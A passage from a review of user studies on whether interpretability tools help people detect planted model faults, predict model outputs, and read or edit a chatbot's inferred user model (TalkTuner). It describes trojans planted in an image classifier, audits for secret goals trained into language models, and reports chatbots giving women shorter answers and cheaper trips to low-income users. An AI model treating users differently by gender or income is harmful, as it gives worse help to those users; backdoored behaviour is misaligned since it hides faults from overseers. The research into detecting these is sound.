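The table gives the median ratings. A useful explanation should lower the rating of the faulty model but not of the sound one.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
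| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people given explanations rated the faulty model 3, while those in the control condition rated it 4. The differences were statistically significant, but a 3 means undecided, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations led people to reject the model. People given influence functions were equally undecided about the sound model. Only the group given both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. This makes sense because TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has thought of. In the automated tests, its results for ordinary concepts did not reveal that a model also relied on a planted cue.

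The warning lowered the faulty model's median rating by one point with TCAV and not at all in the other conditions. This is a smaller effect than one would expect if the tools helped people confirm a fault, although medians on a five-point scale could miss smaller shifts.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (2022)* disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation does this. A good score would show that an explanation contains information about the fault, but people would still have to notice it.

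### Data scientists and suspicious charts

The people in these studies had a few minutes with a model they had never seen. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave professionals more freedom. They interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then built those problems into a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model in a programming notebook and answered questions about them.

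Five of them used SHAP, the attribution method from Dinu and colleagues' placebo study. The other six used a generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate curve for each input. People can read these curves directly, so a GAM needs no separate explanation method. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

| Planted problem | Noticed by |
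|---|---|
| For 10 per cent of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The data came from 1994, and the question was about the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

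The two problems that most people noticed hardly required a tool. One question, for example, asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. Participants noticed the four faults in the data itself only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the questions directed them to the right column, for instance by asking about the relationship between age and income.

The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the charts, which some participants saw but explained away. One remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. The study shows that a visible clue is not enough for people to find a fault. Since nobody worked without a tool, it can't show whether the charts helped, did nothing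 or made people less alert.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw real charts. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. This is close to a placebo condition, although the scrambled charts were misleading as well as uninformative. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the real ones, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and no less willing to deploy the model.

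Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model ready to deploy. At most 6 per cent could accurately say what the score on any of the charts meant. More experienced people read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The survey used ready-made charts and a model whose deployment had no real consequences, which may have encouraged quick answers.

### The same fault with training and feedback

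*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that Kaur and colleagues had no baseline and had not tested each explanation separately. The researchers repeated the missing-ages test with both changes. Before recruiting anyone, they trained a computer program to act as a simulated user, giving it the material that participants would see, to find out whether that material contained enough information to detect the fault. They intended simulated users to screen out unpromising explanations, not to replace people.

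They then recruited 80 crowdworkers, 20 in each of four conditions. Each question showed a scatter plot summarising 1,000 data points, and people decided whether the data contained the fault. They practised on 15 questions, with feedback after every five, and then answered 15 more without feedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the margin of error for the crowdworkers.

| Material shown | Simulated user | Crowdworkers |
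|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100 | 67 ± 12 |
| GAM | 100 | 64 ± 7 |
| LIME | 76 | 48 ± 5 |
| Predictions only | 67 | 41 ± 5 |

People did significantly better with SHAP or GAM than with either LIME or predictions alone. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that an explanation's content can help people find a fault, because all four groups had the same training and the LIME group also saw something that looked like an explanation. The 26-point gap between SHAP and predictions alone probably overstates the benefit, because people who saw only predictions did worse than a coin toss. Something in the plots may have misled them. People who saw SHAP did 17 points better than a coin toss.

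The simulated users ranked the explanations in the same order as people did, but they were far more accurate. Every SHAP plot contained enough information for a perfect score, yet people got a third of the answers wrong. The simulated user's accuracy fell to 84 per cent when it was given SHAP explanations of only ten data points per question, and to 63 per cent when it was given one. An engineer who inspects explanations one at a time could therefore miss a fault that is obvious in a summary. Chen and colleagues tested the redundant education columns only in simulation, not with people.

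Many of these crowdworkers, who had no special expertise, learned to recognise a fault that seven of Kaur and colleagues' eleven data scientists had missed. Unlike the data scientists, the crowdworkers knew there was a particular fault to look for and had practised on examples of it. The comparison is loose, because the data scientists answered open questions about one dataset and the crowdworkers gave yes-or-no answers about many.

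### Images that reveal a trigger

Attribution maps can only explain examples that the user already has, which is a more basic limit on their use for discovering faults. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that create new images instead. A feature synthesis tool starts with a chosen label and adjusts an image step by step until the model strongly predicts that label. If the model has learned to label any image containing a fork as a cicada, the images created for "cicada" may look like forks.

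The researchers planted 12 such associations, called trojans, in a classifier that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. Four responded to a small picture pasted into the image, such as a smiling emoji, and four to a visual style, such as jaguar markings. These eight changed the label in 82 to 100 per cent of test images. The other four responded to ordinary objects, such as a fork or a doughnut, and changed the label in 31 to 43 per cent. The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a routine test would have shown little evidence of the trojans.

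Before turning to synthesis, the researchers tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the pasted triggers, an advantage a real user would lack. They measured how well each heat map matched the trigger's location. Most methods did little better, if at all, than an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using the model.

People then tried to identify the triggers from images synthesised by seven existing methods and two new ones. Each method made 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that came closest to the method's own target. The existing method that helped most on average adjusted the internal settings of an image generator until its pictures fooled the classifier. Casper and colleagues concluded that synthesis achieved more than attribution with less information, but that all the methods had much room for improvement.

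This test comes closer to finding an unknown fault than the earlier ones, because nobody supplied an example of the trigger. But the researchers gave each tool the label the trojan produced and, for trojans that worked on only one kind of picture, the kind of picture. In practice, an engineer would first have to suspect that something was wrong with the label "cicada", or search all 1,000 labels.

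### How much does the distinction explain?

If the difference between confirming and discovering a fault explained the mixed results, people would find faults when they knew what to look for and miss them otherwise. Some of the results fit this pattern. Crowdworkers who had practised on the missing-ages fault often recognised it, while most data scientists who had not been told about it missed it. TCAV led people to reject a faulty model only when they also had a warning.

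Other results don't fit this pattern. Most of the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study named the snow without being warned, and heat maps made people doubt the dog classifier that relied on backgrounds. In the 2022 study, the only one that assigned the warning at random, the warning made no difference to the median rating that people with heat maps gave the faulty model.

The results fit better with the three steps of discovery, in which a user has to encounter the fault, see it in the tool's output, and recognize it as a fault. Snow was in about half of the ten photographs, LIME displayed it as a patch of the picture, and it was plainly irrelevant to the animal. The blurred background fails at the second step because heat maps barely show it, and warning users doesn't make it more visible. The data scientists failed at the third step, because they saw the spike at age 38 but persuaded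 themselves that it was reasonable. The word "movie" would usually be missed at the first step, because a user would have to read dozens of reviews to come across it. However, this account was put together after the results were known, and no experiment has varied the three steps separately.

All of these experiments date from 2016 to 2023, and participants judged image classifiers, simple text classifiers or models of tabular data. A chatbot's faults are harder to define, because the same request can have many acceptable answers. Users can also question a chatbot or test thousands of prompts automatically, so prompting is a stronger baseline than a column of predicted labels. The closest equivalent for language models is an audit in which expert teams search for a goal that other researchers have trained into a model and kept secret.

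## Do explanations help people predict what a model or one of its parts will do?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output on a new input, even when that output is wrong. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict it in this way. An explanation improves simulatability if people predict more accurately with it than without it. Researchers can also test whether people can predict which inputs will make a single part of a network respond. Prediction is a proxy task, so a higher score doesn't guarantee better decisions. But if an explanation doesn't improve people's predictions at all, they probably haven't learned much about the model from it.

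Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers or small models of text and tables.

### How a trial works

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on two kinds of classifier. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census data to predict whether a person had a high income, as Kaur and colleagues' model did.

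In counterfactual simulation trials, people saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted what the model would do with an altered version. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model labelled it positive. In the altered version, "Pretty much sucks" became "Mostly just bothers", but "funny moment" stayed. In three of six answers, people correctly predicted that the label would still be positive.

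People then answered again with an explanation of the original prediction. LIME's explanation showed that "funny" and "moment" had pushed the model towards "positive", and that "sucks" was the only notable word against. The positive words were still there and "bothers" is a similar word to "sucks", so the label was likely to stay the same. This time, five of six answers from people with LIME or a second method were right. The benefit is

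accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it = 83% − 50% = 33 percentage points

Hase and Bansal chose this review to illustrate a success, and six answers are weak evidence. The study's results are averages of this difference over many inputs and people.

The other type of trial was forward simulation. People studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. They never saw explanations of the new inputs, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. LIME's explanations, for instance, include the model's predicted probability. The model was right on half of the new inputs, so anyone who always gave the true label would score 50 per cent.

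*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* pointed out a weakness in the design. Everyone did the round without explanations first, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

### Text and tables

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted the model's output 63 per cent of the time on film reviews and 71 per cent on census data. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with the margin of error.

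| Method | What the explanation shows | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the five most important words or facts | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the prediction very likely | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that reverses the prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
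| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on census data produced a significant gain. When the researchers grouped the same answers by type of trial, prototypes produced a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual trials. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance if every explanation were useless. But the margins of error are so wide that several of the other methods might help by 10 points or more.

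Some explanations failed because they did not apply to the case people had to predict. In one example, the model labelled a review positive, and Anchor's rule was that it would very probably do so if a review contained "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and could not help people predict that the label would change.

People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them predict the model's behavior. The composite was among the highest rated in both datasets, but it did not clearly improve predictions in either. On individual counterfactual trials, the researchers found no evidence that people were right more often when they had rated the explanation highly.

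### When heat maps help

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* tested attribution maps with a stronger design. It recruited 1,150 crowdworkers and assigned each to only one condition, so practice affected every group equally. Participants saw five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without any explanation, though they could look back at the examples. They repeated this twice with different images. One group saw no maps, and a placebo group saw maps of what would naturally draw a viewer's eye, regardless of the model. The other six groups each saw maps from a different attribution method.

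The study had three tasks, each with about 240 people in the final analysis. The first repeated the wolf and husky problem, in which the classifier relies on the background. In the second, a model distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard classifier often confused. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for the two control groups and three of the methods.

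| Material shown | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Placebo maps | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Saliency | 66 | 85 | 60 |

With the wolves, Grad-CAM maps raised people's accuracy by about 21 points over seeing the model's predictions alone. Ribeiro and colleagues' study lacked this comparison. Placebo maps didn't help, so the benefit came from the maps' content. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Three helped significantly with the wolves and three with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped with both.

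A likely reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not what the model detected there. A viewer can guess the rule if the map highlights snow, but if it highlights a fox's face, the viewer still doesn't know which detail of the face mattered. The researchers found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation, but with only three tasks the evidence is suggestive at best. The maps' faithfulness, as measured by a standard automated score, did not explain the failure.

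### Believing wrong predictions

In the wolf and fox tasks, half the predictions people saw were wrong, but nobody had to identify the wrong ones. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell right predictions from wrong ones. It reports 19 small studies with 50 crowdworkers in each, covering two kinds of heat map and two kinds of model that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanation.

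People believed 66 to 76 per cent of the right predictions, depending on the explanation, but also 54 to 67 per cent of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. The study can't establish that, because no group judged predictions without explanations. People may have assumed that the model was usually right. The researchers left out a group without explanations because, with the names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

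The numbers do measure how much the explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. With Grad-CAM maps, people believed right predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The largest gap was 20 points, for ProtoPNet, a model that matches parts of the bird to stored images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid some of the information such models use, including how strongly each stored image matched, so the test may have been unfair to them.

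In another task, closer to simulation, people saw four heat maps, one for each possible species, and chose the species they thought the model had predicted. With a model called BagNet, they chose correctly only 50 per cent of the time when the model was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The maps contained the answer, because BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the most evidence, displayed in red, but the maps of the leading candidates looked too similar for people to tell which had the most.

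Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the larger figure for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Plain examples as a baseline

The groups without explanations in these experiments could usually learn from examples of what the model does, so an explanation has to help people beyond what they learn from the examples. People who saw only pictures of leaves and the model's predictions were right three-quarters of the time.

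In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) focused on this comparison. They trained a classifier on computer-generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks. It relied mainly on the position of the legs, but also on the animal's colour and the shape of the blocks. It did not systematically use the background or the animal's posture. Participants judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the model, which tests what they had learned about the model rather than whether they could predict its outputs.

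The 240 participants saw one of three displays:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how certain the model was of each animal. It used only the model's outputs.
- Counterfactual pictures showed each animal changing until the model's answer changed. To make them, the researchers added a multiple of the classifier's weights to its internal features, much as a steering vector does, and converted the result back into a picture.
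- Concepts were directions found by decomposing the model's activations. Each concept came with example pictures in which the matching regions were highlighted.

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements among the 192 people who remained after the researchers removed careless or confused answers.

| Display | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of examples | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 |
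| Counterfactual pictures | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

Counterfactual pictures did not work significantly better than the grid overall. They made the colour bias easier to notice, but the method also changed the background very slightly, and some people concluded that the background mattered. Which to choose therefore depends on whether missing a bias is worse than suspecting one that isn't there.

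People shown the concepts did worse than chance. Of the explanations in these experiments, the concepts are the most similar to sparse autoencoder features, since both come from decomposing activations. People struggled because the highlights often covered the entire animal, which didn't tell them whether its colour, shape or legs had mattered. Sixt and colleagues expected this and had designed the pictures to challenge methods that highlight regions. The result therefore suggests that highlighting regions is a poor way to display concepts, but it doesn't show that people couldn't use the same concepts in another form.

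### Predicting how one unit responds

Plain examples have also done well in tests on parts of a network. An image classifier contains thousands of units, each responding to some pattern in the picture. To show this pattern, researchers often use feature visualisation, which works like the synthesis tools that Casper and colleagues tested but creates images for a unit instead of a label. These images can contain repeated eyes or patches of fur. A simpler method is to find the photographs that activate the unit most.

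*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic images with natural photographs as explanations of what activates a unit in a neural network. In each trial, people saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, with ten people, they were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without either, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They answered nearly four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was larger, at 72 per cent with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs, and experts did no better than lay people.

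Photographs may have an advantage here because the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users want to know how a unit behaves on natural pictures. A more serious limit is that one of the two new images activated the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) notes that telling two such images apart is easier than predicting the unit's response to a randomly chosen image.

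Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* People saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. This tests whether they know which part of the picture the unit responds to. Each of the five groups had 50 crowdworkers. They were right 60 per cent of the time with no reference images, 67 per cent with synthetic images, and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other alternatives. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent.

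In this task, photographs no longer helped people more than synthetic images did. The two helped about equally, even though synthetic images are supposed to isolate what causes a unit's response. Either kind helped by about 7 points, far less than the 30 to 40 points in the first experiment. Many people could apparently recognise the kind of picture a unit responded to most strongly without knowing what in the picture caused the response.

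The baseline in these tests differs from the one in Sixt and colleagues' study, which was a grid of inputs and outputs that anyone who can use the model could make. Here the baseline is a set of photographs that activate a unit. Finding them requires recording the unit's activations, which is already a simple way of using the model's internals. The studies of units therefore favour simple displays over elaborate ones, but they don't show that people can do without access to internals.

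### Are newer and larger models easier to read?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger vision models have units that are easier to interpret, as they might if a larger network has room to give each concept its own unit. The study used more than 1,900 crowdworkers and 767 units from nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images.

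The task was the same as in Borowski and colleagues' study. For each of the nine models, people were right about 80 per cent of the time with photographs as references and less often with synthetic images. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and some of the latest appeared slightly harder.

The researchers then made the task a little harder for two of the models by replacing the photographs that activated a unit most and least with slightly less extreme ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and fell nearly to chance when they were synthetic images. The high scores on the easier task are therefore little evidence of how well people could predict how a unit usually behaves.

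Even the scores on the easy task were inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a placebo version that replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones that activated the unit moderately. People should have been guessing, but they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for one model and 53.6 per cent for another, because they could still use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. In the 2023 study, the first model had scored 83 per cent and the second 80, but subtracting the placebo scores puts the second 3 to 4 points ahead. This flaw doesn't explain why photographs beat synthetic images, since Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they showed no weakly activating images.

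Colin and colleagues then replaced units with sparse autoencoder features and dropped the two-way choice. For each feature, people saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where it was active. They clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Clicking on the most active spot scored 100, and clicking on a spot of average activity scored 50. The analysis covered 377 people and six models, across separate clicking and description tasks.

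Typical scores ranged from 71 to 86, so people could often predict where a feature would appear. A model trained in the traditional way, on labelled images, scored highest. Four newer general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv3, scored 71 to 80. A model's performance on other visual tasks did not predict how readable its features were. Models whose features were active in small, compact areas tended to score higher.

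These scores compare models but don't measure how much the explanation helped, because someone who saw no explanation and clicked on the main object might also score above 50. People's confidence can't replace a test either, because when they described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

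### Language models

Few studies seem to have directly tested whether explanations drawn from a language model's internals help people predict what the model or one of its parts will do. The closest studies either have people do something other than predict, use explanations that don't come from internals, or use another model in place of people.

*Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced a type of sparse autoencoder, asked five people to look at passages that activated each feature and answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature mostly stood for a single concept. They rated three types of autoencoder about equally interpretable. A "yes" shows that a rater saw a pattern in those passages, but it doesn't show that the rater could predict whether a new passage would activate the feature.

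*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to use automatically discovered concepts to predict the outputs of text classifiers on 20 beer reviews and 20 news items. The classifiers were right on 80 to 90 per cent of these, so people could score well by giving the correct label themselves. Hase and Bansal had balanced right and wrong predictions to prevent this. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language-model judges, but it uses explanations that the model writes about its own answers.

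Other researchers use a language model as the predictor, as Guo and colleagues did with sparse autoencoder features. One reason is the cost of testing people. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and sparse autoencoders for language models can have far more features than that. In the *ConSim* (2025) procedure, either a person or a language model studies a set of concepts and some examples, then predicts a classifier's outputs on new text. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict correctly without using the explanation. A high score would then not show whether the explanation would help a person.

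The same paper cites work by Hong and Roth in which a model's written reasoning was a much better guide to its behaviour than feature attributions put into words. Written reasoning is therefore a second strong baseline for language models, besides plain examples. A direct test would show one group which features were active while a model answered some prompts, give a second group only the answers, and give a third the answers with the model's written reasoning. All three groups would then predict how the model responds to new prompts.

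## Does seeing and editing a chatbot's picture of its user help?

TalkTuner is a chatbot with a dashboard that shows what the model has encoded about the user, such as their likely age, and lets the user change it. Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues presented it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) and tested it with 19 people, in the first user study of such a dashboard. Participants liked it, and some found the chatbot treating groups of people differently. But the study couldn't measure whether the dashboard helped them find more of these differences than they would have by typing alone.

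### A question about clothes

In 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a formal work event. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address. ChatGPT addressed Viégas as a man and recommended a suit (Weaver, 2025, *Inside the Black Box*). When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. In English, the same assumption could have shaped the advice without appearing in the grammar.

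*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposed that chatbots use simple gauges to display their user model, which is whatever the network encodes about the person it is talking to. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if the chatbot was giving fashion advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and the stakes are higher for medical or legal advice. The paper also proposed a second display for the system model, which covers the chatbot's own state, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact.

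The proposal depends on two conjectures: that networks contain interpretable models of the world, and that simplified readings from those models would help users. Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user study and had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. They also acknowledged a simpler explanation of the Portuguese example. Text that mentions a dress is more often addressed to a woman, so a program that only tracked which words tend to follow others could have made the same switch.

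A chatbot's picture of its user will often be wrong, which Viégas and Wattenberg thought made displaying it more useful. In a Tesla, the cars drawn on the dashboard sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the system doesn't perceive the road perfectly. A gauge wavering between "child" and "adult" could likewise prompt a user to clarify their age. Viégas and Wattenberg were less sure which attributes to display. Automated guesses about gender cause many problems, and a programmer might take offence at an estimate of their skill, even an accurate one.

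### Reading the user model

The TalkTuner researchers looked for a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta with 13 billion parameters. To train probes, they generated conversations labelled with the user's attributes by having two language models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself, play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Age had four categories, from child to older adult, education and socioeconomic status had three each, and gender had two. The researchers removed a non-binary category because, according to their project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the generated conversations conflated non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

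The researchers ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot was about to name the attribute, and trained the reading probes on the activation at that point. The dashboard shows the probes' outputs as confidence scores, updated after every turn.

The probes were right on 94 to 98 per cent of the synthetic conversations, which looks like strong evidence of a user model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether it is. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations using only short sequences of words and letters, with no access to the chatbot. The table gives the percentage of conversations that each method classified correctly. (The control probes belong to the editing tool described below.)

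| Attribute | Guessing | Text alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 | 95 |

Every reading probe's score was within the margin of error of the text classifier's. The role-playing models wrote conversations that made the user's attribute obvious, so a probe could score highly by picking up obvious words that any representation of the text would preserve. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the chatbot represents its user's attributes.

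Some of the clues were also specific to the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, accuracy fell to 88 per cent for age, 90 for socioeconomic status and 76 for gender. Real people might differ from either model's simulated users even more than those simulated users differ from each other.

### Editing it

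Users edit the chatbot's picture of them by steering the model. When someone selects "male" on the dashboard, the system uses a probe's weights as the steering vector and regenerates the reply, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged.

The researchers found that the probes best at reading an attribute were not the best at changing the chatbot's answers. A reading probe only has to separate the groups when the chatbot is about to name the attribute, whereas a control probe has to alter advice about clothes or cars. So they trained a second set of probes for control, using activations from the end of the user's latest message, where the chatbot begins its reply. These were slightly less accurate as classifiers, as the table shows.

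The researchers tested the control probes on 30 questions per attribute. For each attribute, the answer changed as intended on at least 28 of the 30 questions (a success rate of 0.93 to 1.00). The effect grew with the steering strength. As the researchers pushed the user model further towards "upper class", the chatbot recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars.

This is better evidence than the reading accuracy, because the text stayed the same and only the activations changed. It shows that the chatbot's answers respond to these directions, but not that the chatbot was already using them for a particular user before anyone adjusted the controls.

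### What the 19 participants did and thought

Each participant used an ordinary chat window, the same window with a read-only dashboard, and the same window with a dashboard they could edit. They asked the chatbot to help them choose an outfit for a party, plan a trip and design an exercise programme.

The user model became more accurate as conversations went on, and after six turns it was right about participants' age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women. These figures are all well below the scores on synthetic conversations.

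The 78 per cent is hard to judge without a baseline, because most participants were highly educated. Suppose that all 19 were adults and 17 had been to college. A dashboard that always displayed "adult" and "college" and tossed a coin for gender would then be right about

(19 + 17 + 9.5) ÷ 57 = 80 per cent

of the time. TalkTuner's readings did change during conversations, so it wasn't doing anything as crude as this. But a more varied group would have been a harder test. The gap between men and women is also uncertain, since a few individuals could account for much of it in a group this small.

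On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their desire to see the user model at 6.11 on average and their desire to use the dashboard at 6.00. In interviews, eight people were surprised that a user model existed and by how accurate it was, seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it again.

Some participants also found it uncomfortable. One pointed out that a person of low socioeconomic status might not like having to select "low" by hand. Others worried about privacy or disliked the thought of a machine analysing them. But a participant quoted by Weaver preferred a visible, adjustable user model to a hidden one.

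The privacy worries are about what the chatbot infers, with or without a dashboard, and people seem to be poor at judging this unaided. *Beyond PII* (2025) asked people in the United States to estimate which of eight private attributes a language model could infer from innocuous texts, and then to rewrite the texts to prevent it. They did only slightly better than chance at the first task, and most of their rewrites failed. A dashboard could in principle show people these inferences, but that wouldn't settle who else may use them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked 18 people what they thought of each of twelve inferences and, separately, which uses of it they would accept. TalkTuner's ratings don't distinguish between people's views of an inference and their views of its uses.

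### Did the dashboard help people find biases?

The most promising result came from the third interface, where participants changed an attribute, regenerated the answer and compared the two versions. Some noticed that the chatbot gave women shorter and less detailed answers than men. In another case, it shortened a trip to the Maldives after the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, although nobody had asked it to.

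Anyone can look for such differences by prompting. A user could write "I'm on a low income" in one chat, leave it out of another and compare the itineraries. TalkTuner makes this quicker and keeps everything else in the conversation the same. It may also suggest the idea to people who wouldn't have thought of it. The study didn't measure whether these advantages help people find more biases. It had no list of known biases for participants to find and no comparison group that searched for them by prompting.

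Random variation could also make a difference between two answers look like a bias. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so an itinerary may change when a user regenerates it with the same settings. Someone comparing answers from before and after using the switch can't tell whether the switch or chance caused a difference. A placebo switch that regenerated the answer without steering would show how often people report biases that aren't there.

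Steering may also exaggerate how differently the chatbot treats rich and poor users. The apartments in its answers became more expensive as the steering became stronger, so how much the "upper class" and "lower class" answers differ depends partly on the strength the designers chose. Without steering, the chatbot's answers to rich and poor users might differ less, or not at all. Researchers could check this by comparing steered answers with those the chatbot gives to people who really belong to each group.

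### What the ratings can show

Participants filled in the questionnaire after the first and third interfaces but not after the second. The third interface let them both see and edit the user model, so a change in their ratings could come from seeing it, editing it, or both. If everyone used the interfaces in the same order, practice with the chatbot could also have caused any change.

The study also had no placebo dashboard, such as one showing readings from a different participant's conversation. People like watching moving gauges that seem to describe them, so participants who saw someone else's readings might also have reported greater transparency. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, random heat maps helped almost as much as real ones. Transparency ratings are self-reports, so a placebo could raise them even more easily.

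The findings on trust are harder to interpret. *Demo of our TalkTuner system* reports that participants trusted the chatbot more when its user model was accurate, and that discovering stereotyped behaviour often lowered their trust. Losing trust over stereotypes seems reasonable, but trusting a chatbot because its user model is accurate could mislead people. A chatbot can correctly identify someone as a 60-year-old woman and still give her bad medical advice, or give her worse advice because of her age or sex.

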